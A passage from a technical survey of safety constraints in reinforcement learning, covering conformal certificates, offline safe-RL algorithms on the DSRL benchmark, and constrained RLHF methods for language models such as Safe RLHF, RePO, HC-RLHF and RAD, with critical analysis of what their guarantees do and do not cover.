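The guarantee holds on average over situations and calibration sets, and it requires the environment to respond to actions as it did before. It also assumes exact weights. Calculating these over several rounds of improvement requires too much computation, so Prinster and colleagues approximated them in their experiments.

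In tests on choosing training examples for three prediction tasks, the method kept infeasible choices within a 20% limit, and in some cases the resulting model was more accurate than without it. In a task modelled on protein design, over 80% of the uncontrolled policy's proposals were soon infeasible. With limits set above 60%, the method controlled that rate and slightly improved the best design found, probably because the system wasted fewer trials. These results are encouraging for exploration, but tolerances of 20% or 60% are far looser than most safety applications would allow.

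### Certifying a training set

A guarantee about data can be available before any policy exists. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) starts with a fixed collection of recorded episodes, some of which exceed the budget. It scores each episode's safety with a model trained on comparisons between short clips, keeps the episodes that score above a threshold, and trains a policy to imitate them.

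The method chooses the threshold using 200 random episodes, each of which a labeller marks as unsafe if it exceeded the budget. It first tests the top 15% of episodes by score, which include about 30 of the 200. If four or fewer of those 30 are unsafe, an exact test rejects, at the 10% level, the hypothesis that more than a quarter of the selected episodes are unsafe. The method then keeps lowering the threshold until a test fails, and returns the last threshold that passed. If the first test fails, it issues no certificate and uses a cautious selection instead.

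The guarantee limits the probability of certifying a selection that is more than 25% unsafe to at most 10%. It holds if the calibration sample is random and the labels are correct, regardless of the quality of the scores. Haroon and Fleming redrew the calibration sample 2,000 times for each of many combinations of task, training run and sample size. The highest rate of false certification for any combination was 7.8%.

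Refusals count as successes in this low rate. On one task, the method issued a certificate in under 1% of draws, and every one of those certificates was wrong. Haroon and Fleming therefore recommend reporting any certificate with an estimate of how often the method would issue one. Dividing 10% by that estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that a certificate is false.

The method certified a selection of episodes on four of 15 simulated robot tasks, and the trained policies kept their mean cost within budget on 12. On a swimming task, only 14.5% of the selected episodes were unsafe, but the policy that imitated them had a mean cost of 59 against a budget of 20, so training on mostly safe episodes does not guarantee a safe policy.

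Haroon and Fleming also tested the finished policies. They pooled test episodes from all 15 tasks and, using the exact binomial method, put the share of episodes over budget at 22.4%, compared with 62.7% for policies that imitated all the data. The pooled figure does not bound the rate on any single task. A separate bound on mean cost certified ten of the 15 tasks in every training run. All the labels came from the benchmark's cost function, so the experiments do not show how well the method works when human labelers make mistakes.

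### Certifying the decision to deploy

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) uses its certificate to decide whether to approve a whole policy. The designer first specifies the operating conditions, 70% normal and 30% stressful in the experiments, and calls a policy unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of scenarios. The system stress-tests the policy in simulation, concentrating on conditions near the boundary between success and failure. A learned model then predicts the policy's failure rate, and the system adds a conformal margin computed from 500 other policies. It approves the policy if the total is at most 5%, rejects it if the original prediction is above 5%, and otherwise abstains and leaves a conventional controller in control.

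The stress tests deliberately over-represent difficult conditions, so the labels for the 500 calibration policies come from fresh scenarios drawn from the specified operating conditions. The theorem then limits the probability that a policy is both unsafe and approved to at most 10%, averaged over policies and calibration sets. If the system approved only one policy in five, half of the approved policies could be unsafe without violating this guarantee.

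In simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant, 4.4% of approved policies were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. The system reached a definite decision on 88.6% of policies. Jang and colleagues call this percentage coverage, but it does not measure how often a bound holds.

The proof also requires the new policy to be exchangeable with the calibration policies, which came from 18 training configurations, each run about 28 times. A policy that a designer picks because it looks best, or trains with a new method, does not meet this requirement.

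Changes in operating conditions also weaken the results. When real conditions differed from those specified by 10%, the share of approved policies that were unsafe rose from 4.4% to 7.2%. With a 30% difference it reached 19.4%, which regular recalibration reduced to 9.2%.

If the designer knows how conditions have changed, the weighting described earlier for old labels can also correct the calibration data. Avery and colleagues give the example of a treatment calibrated at one hospital and used at another with older patients. Weighting by age works in this case only if patients of the same age respond the same way at both hospitals.

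Reweighting the calibration data cannot make up for a kind of failure that is missing from them. When Feldman and colleagues recorded collisions with obstacles on both sides of a room, the alarm's miss rate stayed near the permitted 5%, even when the share of collisions on each side later changed. The miss rate rose steeply if they had recorded collisions on only one side and collisions on the other side then became more common.

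Adaptive conformal prediction does not require knowledge of the change. *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Zhou, Zhang and Luo, 2025) uses it to adjust a robot's safety margin while the robot learns. After each step, the method widens the margin if the last bound failed and narrows it slightly if the bound held. With a target of 5%, one failure widens the margin as much as 19 successes narrow it, so about one bound in 20 fails over a long run. Because the margin widens only after a failure, the method suits frequent, recoverable errors but offers little protection against a first catastrophic one.

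## Learning within a cost limit from a fixed dataset

A system that learns by acting can correct a wrong cost estimate, but sometimes only after an accident. Where trial and error is too dangerous or expensive, offline reinforcement learning can train a policy on a fixed dataset of past behaviour, such as logs from a power plant or human drivers. Each record contains a state, the action taken, the reward, the cost and the next state. The new policy does not act in the environment until training is over.

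### Actions the data never tested

The new policy may choose an out-of-distribution action, meaning one that the training data hardly cover, and the reward and cost estimates for such an action are unreliable. For example, a dataset might show that every driver braked before a certain bend, some hard and some gently, and that the gentle brakers arrived sooner and had no more accidents. A network that extends this trend will predict that not braking at all is faster still and just as safe. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system would try this, leave the road and correct the estimate. Offline, it can't try the action to correct the estimate, and training pushes the policy towards not braking because the estimated reward is high and the estimated cost is low.

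The error also spreads to actions that the data do cover. A cost critic trains its prediction for a recorded action on the target

c + γ E[Q_c(s′, a′)],

where c is the recorded cost, s′ is the recorded next state, Q_c is the critic's prediction of future cost and γ is a discount factor such as 0.99. The action a′ comes from the new policy, not from the data. If a′ is out of distribution, a guess about its cost becomes part of the training target for the step before.

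An obvious remedy is to limit the estimated cost and also require the new policy to stay close to the recorded behaviour. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that these two requirements can conflict. If half the recorded episodes have zero cost and half have a cost of 60, a policy that reproduces the mixture has a mean cost of about 30, which exceeds a limit of 25. Training only on the safe half avoids this but discards useful experience. A driver who crashed near the end of a route may have driven the first part better than anyone else, and the best policy would then combine that part with a safe ending from another recording.

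### Making unfamiliar actions look costly

Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ), the algorithm that Xu and colleagues propose, treats unfamiliar actions as if they were unsafe. It has three parts:

1. The cost critic minimises its usual prediction error minus α times the average cost it predicts for unfamiliar actions. Here α is a weight, not the size of a tail. It grows until that average reaches 1.5 times the budget.
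2. The reward critic counts future reward only if the next action's estimated cost is within budget. Otherwise it sets the future reward to zero.
3. The policy learns to maximise estimated reward, again with zero in place of the reward of any action whose estimated cost is over budget.

To recognise unfamiliar actions, CPQ trains a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each recorded action into a short code and reconstructs the action from it. Training makes the codes of recorded actions roughly follow a standard normal distribution. CPQ classifies a proposed action as unfamiliar if its code is far from that distribution.

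Raising the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions also raises it for nearby familiar ones. In preliminary experiments, Xu and colleagues found that a Lagrange multiplier worked poorly with this distorted critic. CPQ therefore uses the estimated cost only for a yes-or-no test.

Zero is a pessimistic substitute for future reward only if rewards are never negative, which Xu and colleagues assume. If every step had a reward of −1, the forbidden actions would look best. The test also compares only future cost with the whole budget, so a car that has already used 20 of its 25 points could still take an action with an expected future cost of 20.

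### Reweighting the data

Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *COptiDICE*, avoid predicting the cost of untested actions. Their algorithm instead weights the recorded steps, in the same way that weighting old episodes can correct an estimate of a new policy's violation rate. Let w(s, a) be the frequency with which the new policy would reach state s and take action a, divided by the frequency in the data. The new policy's average cost per step is then

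E[w(s, a) × c(s, a)],

where the average is over the recorded steps.

The weights must satisfy a flow condition, under which a policy can be in a state only as often as it starts there or arrives from other states. COptiDICE optimizes the weights for high reward, subject to this condition and the cost limit, with a penalty for departing from the data. It then trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions in proportion to their weights.

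In tests, limiting the estimated cost itself could lead to severe violations. Lee and colleagues explain that errors in estimated reward may do little harm if the better actions still rank higher, whereas the cost estimate has to be compared with a fixed number. COptiDICE therefore limits an upper bound on the cost. To compute it, the method reweights the recorded samples again, choosing the weights that raise the estimated cost most while staying within a chosen distance ε of the original data.

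For example, suppose the new policy behaves like the recorded one, and a tenth of steps have a cost of 1 while the rest have none. Leaving aside the flow condition, ε = 0.01 lets the share of costly steps rise to about 14.5%, which raises the estimated cost from 0.10 to about 0.145 per step. In COptiDICE, the designer adjusts ε, which has no stated error probability. The bound also cannot account for harms that are absent from the data.

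### The DSRL benchmark and its first results

*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced DSRL, a common benchmark for these methods with 38 simulated tasks and more than 75,000 recorded episodes. Twenty-one tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium, where robots reach goals, press buttons or run under a speed limit. Eight come from Bullet-Safety-Gym, which has shorter episodes, and nine from the driving simulator MetaDrive. To obtain varied data, Liu and colleagues trained policies under many cost limits and removed episodes that were too similar in reward and cost.

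DSRL reports a normalised reward and a normalised cost. The normalised reward is 0 for the lowest recorded reward on a task and 1 for the highest. The normalised cost is the mean cost divided by the budget, and a policy counts as safe if this ratio is below 1.

In the original study, each method was trained at three budgets, with three runs per budget and 20 test episodes per run. CPQ had a normalised cost below 1 on 11 of the 23 tasks in the main comparison, and COptiDICE on seven. Imitating only the recorded episodes that were within budget met that limit on 19, though usually with modest reward. CPQ's cost was about 10 and 13 times the budget on two button-pressing tasks, while on three driving tasks it had almost no cost but earned less than the lowest recorded reward.

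Liu and colleagues attribute this inconsistency to errors in the cost estimate. An estimate that is too low makes the penalty negligible, and one that is too high makes the policy overcautious. Their published scores average results across the three budgets, which can hide a failure at the strictest one. For example, a method with normalised costs of 1.5, 0.8 and 0.4 would count as safe because its average is 0.9.

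### How a better optimiser lost track of cost

COptiDICE belongs to a family of reweighting methods called DICE. Later DICE methods earned more reward on large tasks by using a semi-gradient, a simplified update that ignores part of the effect of changing the network. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that this simplification changes what the weights measure. The weights then measure only how much more often the new policy takes an action once it is in a given state, and no longer how much more often it reaches that state.

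The resulting cost estimate can be far too low. Suppose recorded drivers turned right at a junction in 10% of episodes, and every right turn led to a dangerous road where the next step cost 1. If a new policy always turns right, the simplified method gives right turns a weight of 10. But on the dangerous road the new policy acts as the recorded drivers did, so those steps keep a weight of 1. The estimated cost is 0.1 per episode, while the true cost is 1.

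CORSDICE, the algorithm of Kim and colleagues, adds the missing factor. It first finds the action weights with the simplified method, using reward minus λ times cost. A second optimisation then finds state weights that satisfy the flow condition. The algorithm estimates cost using the product of the two weights, and uses that estimate to adjust the Lagrange multiplier λ. In the example, the dangerous road gets a state weight of 10, which raises the estimated cost to 1.

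Kim and colleagues checked the correction by predicting the reward of trained policies on three locomotion tasks. The correction reduced the typical error from 91 to 21, 88 to 26 and 112 to 9. On DSRL, CORSDICE kept normalised cost below 1 on all 38 tasks, with an average reward of 0.48. Imitating only safe episodes kept cost below 1 on 30 tasks, with an average reward of 0.40. COptiDICE did so on about a third of the tasks.

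CORSDICE limits its best estimate of cost without adding an upper bound. Its success suggests that part of the earlier trouble came from poor cost estimates rather than too little pessimism. It aims to use as much of the budget as possible, so many of its cost scores are close to the limit, including one of 0.99. With only 100 test episodes per task, the true mean could easily be above the limit when the measured mean is that close.

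*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces O3SRL, which repeatedly trains a policy with an ordinary offline method on reward minus λ times cost, while an online optimisation algorithm chooses λ. The practical version does not separately evaluate each policy's cost from the data.

### A cost bound with a diffusion model

Recorded behaviour often contains several good ways to do the same thing. If half of drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a policy that learns their average action drives into it. In *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) therefore represent the recorded actions with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic examples. A diffusion model can capture both routes but is slow to run, because it removes the noise in many steps.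 Their method, DRCORL, uses it only in training, to penalise a simpler, faster policy for actions unlike the recorded ones. The form of the penalty encourages the policy to settle on one of the recorded routes.

To estimate cost, DRCORL trains several critics and takes their mean plus k standard deviations, the ensemble version of an upper confidence bound. The update improves only reward when this estimate is well below the budget, and reduces only cost when it is well above. In between, DRCORL combines the update directions for reward and cost. If they conflict, it first removes from each the part that opposes the other. For example, if (1, 0) is the best direction for reward and (−1, 1) the best for cost, the corrected directions are (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). A small enough step along their average, (0.25, 0.75), improves both reward and cost.

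Guo and colleagues prove that the new policy's expected cost is at most that of the recorded behaviour plus a term that grows with the difference between the policy and that behaviour. This term is large in practice. With a discount of 1% per step and a maximum cost of 1 per step, a difference of only 0.0001 on the measure they use adds at least 141 to the bound, which is more than the highest possible discounted cost of 100.

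In the main experiments, DRCORL kept normalised cost below 1 on four speed-limit tasks, with rewards between 0.68 and 0.88. On the tasks where Guo and colleagues varied the budget, it also stayed within budgets of 10, 20 and 30. Four similar tasks are a narrow test, and the main experiments do not separate the effect of the cost bound from that of the diffusion model.

### Feasible and viable states

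A car travelling too fast to stop before a wall has not yet hit anything, but no action can prevent the collision. Researchers call a state feasible, or viable, if some policy could avoid every future violation from there. Several recent methods try to learn which states are feasible, so that the policy can act before a violation becomes unavoidable.

In 2024, Zheng and colleagues applied this approach to offline learning with an algorithm called FISOR. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) uses feasibility labels to train a model of safe actions and a safety classifier, and combines them with pessimistic estimates of reward and cost.

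*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) builds on FISOR. Its method, FOCAL, gives each state a hazard of −1 if it has no cost and 25 if it has any. A critic then learns the worst future hazard under the best recorded actions, and a positive value means a violation looks unavoidable. The critic learns only from recorded actions, so it avoids estimating the hazard of untested ones.

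Training moves the policy towards higher reward where a violation looks avoidable and towards lower hazard where it looks unavoidable. In both cases, a penalty keeps the policy close to the recorded action. At deployment, FOCAL generates 16 candidate actions, discards those with a positive hazard and takes the remaining one with the highest estimated reward. If none remains, it takes the candidate with the lowest hazard.

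FISOR instead imitates recorded actions with weights that grow exponentially with their estimated advantage. Overestimating an advantage by enough to add three to the exponent multiplies the weight by about 20, so a moderate error can dominate training. When Keswani and colleagues used exponential weights in FOCAL on two tasks, cost varied more during training and sometimes exceeded the budget.

Discounting makes FOCAL's critic less sensitive to distant dangers. If a violation is certain t steps ahead and every state before it is free of cost, the learned value is −1 + 26 × 0.99ᵗ. This falls below zero once t reaches 325, so the critic would wrongly classify the state as feasible. Such errors are possible in tasks with 1,000-step episodes, though most unavoidable accidents are much closer.

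Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this fading by using yes-or-no labels. Their method, MoViL, works as follows:

1. Start with all states that have no cost.
2. Train a classifier to estimate how often the recorded actions lead from each state to another state still in the set. Remove states for which this probability is below 10%.
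3. Repeat with the smaller set until it stops changing much. After k rounds, the set should contain the states from which the system can stay safe for k steps. If a recorded episode did stay safe for k steps from a state, keep that state whatever the classifier predicts.
4. Train a second classifier to predict whether a particular action leads to a state in the set.
5. Train a policy to imitate the best recorded episodes within budget. Before each action, check that the second classifier's score is at least 0.99. If it is not, choose the action with the lowest predicted cost from ten candidates.

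Wang and Zhang prove that this procedure keeps only viable states if the classifiers are accurate enough and each action has a single possible result. With random outcomes, the 10% threshold can fail to separate a state where a tenth of the recorded actions are completely safe from one where every action fails 90% of the time. Both states remain in the set, so the second classifier can approve an action that leads to the state where every action usually fails.

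### Comparing the newest methods

Keswani and colleagues tested eight methods on 26 DSRL tasks, with a budget of 10 points on Safety-Gymnasium and five on the other two suites. They trained each method three times and ran 20 test episodes after each training run. The table shows the number of tasks on which each method's normalised cost was at most 1, and its average reward for each suite. BCQ-Lag is an offline algorithm with a Lagrange multiplier. CDT is a transformer that generates actions to match a requested reward and cost. LSPC is an earlier method with a generative model similar to FOCAL's.

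| Method | Tasks within budget (of 26) | Reward, Safety-Gymnasium | Reward, Bullet | Reward, MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all data | 0 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| BCQ-Lag | 1 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| COptiDICE | 2 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| CDT | 10 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| CPQ | 12 | 0.05 | 0.32 | −0.06 |
| LSPC | 15 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| FISOR | 26 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| FOCAL | 26 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.35 |

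Only FISOR and FOCAL stayed within budget on every task. FOCAL earned more reward than FISOR on the first two suites and about the same on MetaDrive. It was also faster, taking 1.4 seconds for 1,000 steps of one task, compared with about 18 for FISOR. FISOR is slower because it uses a diffusion model to choose each action. The high rewards near the top of the table came mostly from policies that exceeded the budget.

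Wang and Zhang used the 17 Bullet and MetaDrive tasks, with a budget of 10 on every task. MoViL and GSCO both stayed within budget on all 17. MoViL's average rewards were 0.56 on Bullet and 0.58 on MetaDrive, compared with 0.52 and 0.42 for GSCO, the best competitor. FISOR stayed within budget on 16 tasks, with average rewards of 0.43 and 0.40.

FOCAL and MoViL were tested under different budgets, so their scores cannot be ranked against each other. Results for the same method can also differ greatly between studies. On a driving task with an easy road and dense traffic, FISOR's mean cost was about 1.3 points in the FOCAL experiments and 12.6 in the MoViL experiments. The different budgets probably don't explain this, because FISOR aims for no violations. CORSDICE's 38 tasks used another set-up. Kim and colleagues also tested a version with a diffusion model and tighter budgets on 26 tasks.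 It was within budget on all of them, but nine came from a different selection of Safety-Gymnasium tasks than FOCAL's.

### When stricter settings raised the cost

A stricter safety setting can increase cost. MoViL removes a state if the share of recorded actions that lead from it to safety is below a threshold. On a task where a drone flies in circles, raising this threshold from 0.5% to 20% reduced cost substantially but also reduced reward. At 30%, cost rose again and reward fell further. The stricter threshold may have removed safe states, causing MoViL to reject good actions and rely more often on its backup rule.

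That backup rule is a poor policy by itself. When Wang and Zhang used it at every step, always taking the candidate with the lowest predicted cost, mean cost on the eight Bullet tasks was higher than with the full method and reward was much lower. The predicted costs are for taking the chosen action and then continuing with the recorded behaviour, but the new policy behaves differently.

FOCAL has a setting that controls how widely its candidate actions vary. By default, the range narrows as the agent gets closer to danger. Keswani and colleagues also tried fixed ranges, where a smaller value keeps the candidates closer to typical recorded behaviour. The table shows normalised cost on two tasks.

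| Task | Fixed at 1.0 | Fixed at 0.5 | Fixed at 0.1 | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1.63 | 1.36 | 1.43 | 0.80 |
| DroneRun | 0.80 | 1.26 | 1.33 | 0.58 |

On DroneRun, keeping the policy closer to typical behaviour made it exceed the cost limit. Typical behaviour in these datasets is often unsafe, and staying close to it makes the candidates more similar, so the hazard critic has fewer distinct options to select from.

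In all these cases, the researchers tightened an internal setting rather than the budget itself. They discovered the problem by running policies in a simulator, and Wang and Zhang chose their 10% threshold after such tests. A designer with only recordings could not run such tests before deployment.

### What a low mean cost leaves open

DSRL judges safety by mean cost, which doesn't show how often episodes exceed the budget or by how much. On one driving task, FOCAL had a normalised cost of 0.94, or a mean of 4.7 points against a budget of five. The violation rate in its 60 test episodes could have been 78%, if 47 episodes had a cost of six points each and the rest had none. The CVaR at α = 0.1 could have been as high as 47, if the worst six episodes had accounted for all the cost.

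A mean cost far below the budget is more informative, because CVaR at α = 0.1, the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes, is at most ten times the mean. MoViL's normalised cost was below 0.1 on 16 of its 17 tasks, so on those tasks the worst tenth of test episodes must have averaged less than the budget, and fewer than one test episode in ten can have exceeded it. FOCAL's scores support the same conclusions on ten of its 26 tasks, where normalised cost rounded to zero.

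These conclusions describe only the 60 test episodes. Even if none of the 60 had a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on the average violation rate of the three trained policies would be about 5%. For one of the policies, with 20 episodes, it would be 14%.

Keswani and colleagues also checked individual steps on three tasks where violations occurred. The hazard critic classified the action as feasible in 12.5% to 25.7% of the steps before or during a violation. They acknowledge that FOCAL therefore gives no guarantee for individual states. The critic's error rate was higher on safe steps, 22% to 32% of which it classified as infeasible.

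### What caution blocks and what missing data make impossible

Wang and Zhang compared errors of both kinds on a problem in which a car with limited steering must avoid a round obstacle, where they could compute the correct classification numerically. FISOR classified no doomed states as safe but rejected 5.5% of the safe ones. MoViL rejected only 0.6% of safe states but accepted 0.4% of doomed ones. MoViL was more accurate overall, but only MoViL made errors that lead to a collision, so the better choice depends on how much worse a collision is than rejecting a safe state.

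Training on recordings of dangerous behaviour can make a policy less cautious without making it less safe. When Keswani and colleagues trained FOCAL only on the 20% of episodes with the lowest cost, normalised cost stayed at zero on three tasks, but reward fell from 0.81 to 0.46 on one, fell from 0.83 to 0.27 on another and barely changed on the third. The discarded episodes contained fast, effective behaviour as well as violations, and they may also have helped the critic learn where the danger began.

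FOCAL and MoViL also worked with a random quarter of the data, usually with little loss of reward. This suggests that they can cope with less data, but not that they can cope with poor coverage, because a random quarter still contains most kinds of behaviour. Some violations also remained in FOCAL's low-cost subsets.

If a dataset contains no examples of an action, no algorithm can learn that action's cost from it without further assumptions. Suppose two plants have identical logs, in which operators never opened a particular valve. Opening it would safely save energy in one plant but cause an explosion in the other. Any offline method that uses only the logs must produce the same policy for both. A pessimistic method keeps the valve closed, which prevents the explosion but gives up the energy savings in the first plant. Neither more computation nor certifying which recorded episodes are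 safe would help distinguish the plants, because the valve is closed in every episode.

Avoiding unfamiliar actions also relies on at least one familiar action being safe. If every recorded response to a fault damaged the plant, the data contain no safe response. A feasibility method would classify the fault as unrecoverable even if an untried action, such as opening a valve, would have prevented the damage. A method that stays close to the recorded actions would repeat one of the failures. The designer then needs information or safeguards from outside the dataset, such as a physical model of the plant, a supervised trial or an independent shutdown system.

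## Tail limits and cautious cost bounds in language-model training

A language model is also a policy. The state is the user's prompt plus the text written so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of a word), and the episode ends when the response is finished. The cost comes from a model trained on human judgements. Expected-cost limits, tail limits and confidence bounds also apply here, but a learned cost can be negative, which weakens a limit on the mean because negative costs offset positive ones.

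### Safe RLHF and safety compensation

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train chat assistants. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to increase the predicted reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. A single reward has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a thorough answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful.

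Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, separates the two. Comparisons of helpfulness train a reward model R(x, y), where x is the prompt and y the response. The cost model C(x, y), described earlier, is positive for unsafe responses. Ideally, the language model would maximise average reward while keeping C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every response to every prompt. Dai and colleagues considered this hard to achieve with reinforcement learning and limited the average instead:

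maximise E[R(x, y)], subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ d,

where the budget d is zero or a negative number. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit. They ran three rounds of training on Alpaca-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and before the second and third rounds researchers attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers. Human evaluators judged the final model both more helpful and less harmful than the original.

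In the robot tasks, costs were never negative, so a low mean limited the share of episodes with very high costs. In language-model training, costs can be negative, so a low mean doesn't limit the share of unsafe responses in the same way. If 99% of responses have a cost of 1 and the rest have a cost of −99, the mean is zero and the model meets a budget of zero, although 99% of its responses are unsafe.

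Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, use the term "safety compensation" for low costs on some prompts offsetting high costs on others. In their example, a model answers one prompt with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of 5. The mean of −2.5 meets the limit, so the multiplier falls even though the second response is unsafe. They also took a model whose average cost already met the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe, and found that further training under the expected-cost limit did not make it safer.

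Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO) replaces C with max(C, 0), so a very safe response counts the same as one that is barely safe. Each round of training divides a batch of responses by their cost:

1. For responses with a cost of zero or less, the update improves reward alone.
2. For the others, it improves reward minus λ times cost, divided by 1 + λ to keep the size of the update stable.

In the two-prompt example, the average rectified cost is 2.5 instead of −2.5, so training still penalises the unsafe response. In tests on Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B, RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses during training, including for the model that already met the average limit.

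The average rectified cost also bounds the tail, since setting ν = 0 in the variational formula shows that CVaR is at most E[max(C, 0)]/α. If training reduces the average rectified cost to 0.1, the worst tenth of responses have an average cost of at most 1.

Peng and colleagues prove that limiting the rectified cost to zero is equivalent to requiring every response to be safe. But a language model normally gives every possible response a nonzero probability, so the rectified cost can approach zero without reaching it. Under the usual update rule, λ would then never fall. RePO is therefore best understood as an increasingly heavy penalty on unsafe responses, with no specified limit on the share that may still be unsafe when training stops.

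### HC-RLHF: high confidence about the mean

HC-RLHF, the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, does attach an error probability to its result. It is a Seldonian algorithm whose held-out test puts an upper confidence bound on mean cost. To make the model likely to pass, training uses a stricter limit:

mean cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ d.

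K is the sum of two margins based on Student's t-distribution, one for the size of a training batch and one for the size of the test set. The researchers multiply the first by four and the second by two because training compares many versions of the model and tends to favour those that look safe by luck. With η = 0.1, batches of 64 responses and 4,000 test prompts, K is about 0.69. If the budget is zero and costs have a standard deviation of 10, the training target is a mean cost of −6.9 or below. The final test adds only 0.2 to the observed mean, so a mean of −0.2 would pass.

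Like the Cantelli limit in Canary, the training limit adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean. Canary's multiple depends on the tolerated violation probability, so it stays at 7 for δ = 0.02 however much data the designer has. The training limit's multiple, K, reflects uncertainty about the mean and shrinks towards zero as the data grow. HC-RLHF therefore bounds the mean with high confidence but does not bound the tail. Suppose 90% of responses have a cost of −10 and 10% have a cost of 40. The mean is −5 and the standard deviation is 15, so with 4,000 test prompts the upper bound is about −4.7, and the model passes even though one response in ten is harmful.

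The experiments used Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B, which have 1.5 to about 3 billion parameters. To check the guarantee, the researchers trained the smallest model 30 times on resampled sets of 1,000 prompts, with a budget of zero and η = 0.1. All 30 models passed the test, and all met the limit on a large held-out set. If the trials were independent, this would put the failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence, just within the guaranteed 10%. But the resampled sets overlap, so the evidence is somewhat weaker. Since no model failed, the trials did not show whether the test can detect an unsafe one.

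Another experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on LLaMA3.2-3B at five budgets, using 72,000 training prompts and 4,000 test prompts. Both methods met the budgets of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met those of −9 and −12. Each result comes from a single training run, so the experiment does not establish how often either method fails.

The HC-RLHF models also compared well on quality. When both methods gave safe responses, the reward model scored HC-RLHF's higher in 70% of cases for LLaMA3.2-3B and 92% for Qwen2.5-3B. GPT-4 separately compared the two LLaMA models on 100 unseen prompts. It rated HC-RLHF more helpful on 55 and less helpful on 30, and less harmful on 46 and more harmful on 29. On further prompts about crime, privacy and other sensitive subjects, HC-RLHF won 28% of comparisons, lost 17% and tied the rest. The advantage in helpfulness is fairly clear, but both differences in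 safety could be due to chance. The cost model still classed between 1% and 3% of HC-RLHF's responses as harmful.

### RAD: does the constraint enforce dominance?

Chittepu and colleagues compare the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. Under first-order stochastic dominance, the new model's cost would be no higher at any quantile. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), uses the constraint

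∫ w(q) × max(Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq ≥ κ, for q from 0 to 1.

Here Q_ref(q) and Q_new(q) are the two models' cost quantiles, w(q) is a weight, and κ is the required improvement. RAD estimates these quantiles from sampled responses. It then smooths the comparison with a technique from optimal transport, the mathematics of matching one distribution to another, so that training has a usable gradient.

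The constraint does not enforce dominance, because it adds up the cost reductions at quantiles where the new model is safer and leaves out the increases where it is more harmful. Suppose every response of the reference model has a cost of 0, while the new model has a cost of −20 in 90% of responses and 200 in the rest. With equal weights, the improvement is 0.9 × 20 = 18, which satisfies κ = 10, the value used in the experiments. But the worst tenth of responses is far more harmful than before, and the mean cost has risen from 0 to 2, which would violate the Safe RLHF constraint with a budget of zero.

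Chittepu and colleagues prove that the corresponding risk measure falls by at least κ if no quantile gets worse. They write that the total worsening typically approaches zero as training converges, but the constraint does not require this. A designer who wants dominance could also limit this total worsening.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B with seven different weightings, three times each, and compared the results with Safe RLHF at a budget of −10. Three of the weightings correspond to the mean (uniform weights), VaR and CVaR. In the other four, the weight increases gradually as outcomes get worse. The table gives the share of responses that the cost model classified as safe, which was 55% for the starting model. It also gives comparisons on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, in which GPT-4o-mini judged which response was less harmful.

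| Method | Safe responses | HarmBench wins against Safe RLHF | HarmBench losses against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, uniform | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, VaR | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| RAD, CVaR | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| RAD, linear | 94% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| RAD, Wang | 96% | 24.7% | 25.5% |
| RAD, power | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| RAD, exponential | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

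Five of the seven versions produced a larger share of safe responses than Safe RLHF, and two produced a smaller share. The CVaR version had a lower CVaR than Safe RLHF but a higher mean cost, as expected from a method that concentrates on the tail. The power and exponential versions had the clearest advantage on HarmBench. Several other differences are smaller than the variation between training runs.

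### Risk at the level of tokens

*Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats each token as a separate step and applies a nested risk measure along the response. The measure is either nested CVaR or the entropic risk measure, which gives exponentially more weight to worse outcomes. Training first makes the model more helpful, and a second stage makes it safer. In both stages, the model learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward or cost model.

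In the training loss, however, the risk measure applies to how much the new model changes the probability of each possible next token compared with the model from the previous stage, not to harm. The loss therefore discourages large changes in behaviour. This may preserve existing skills, but it controls severe harm only indirectly.

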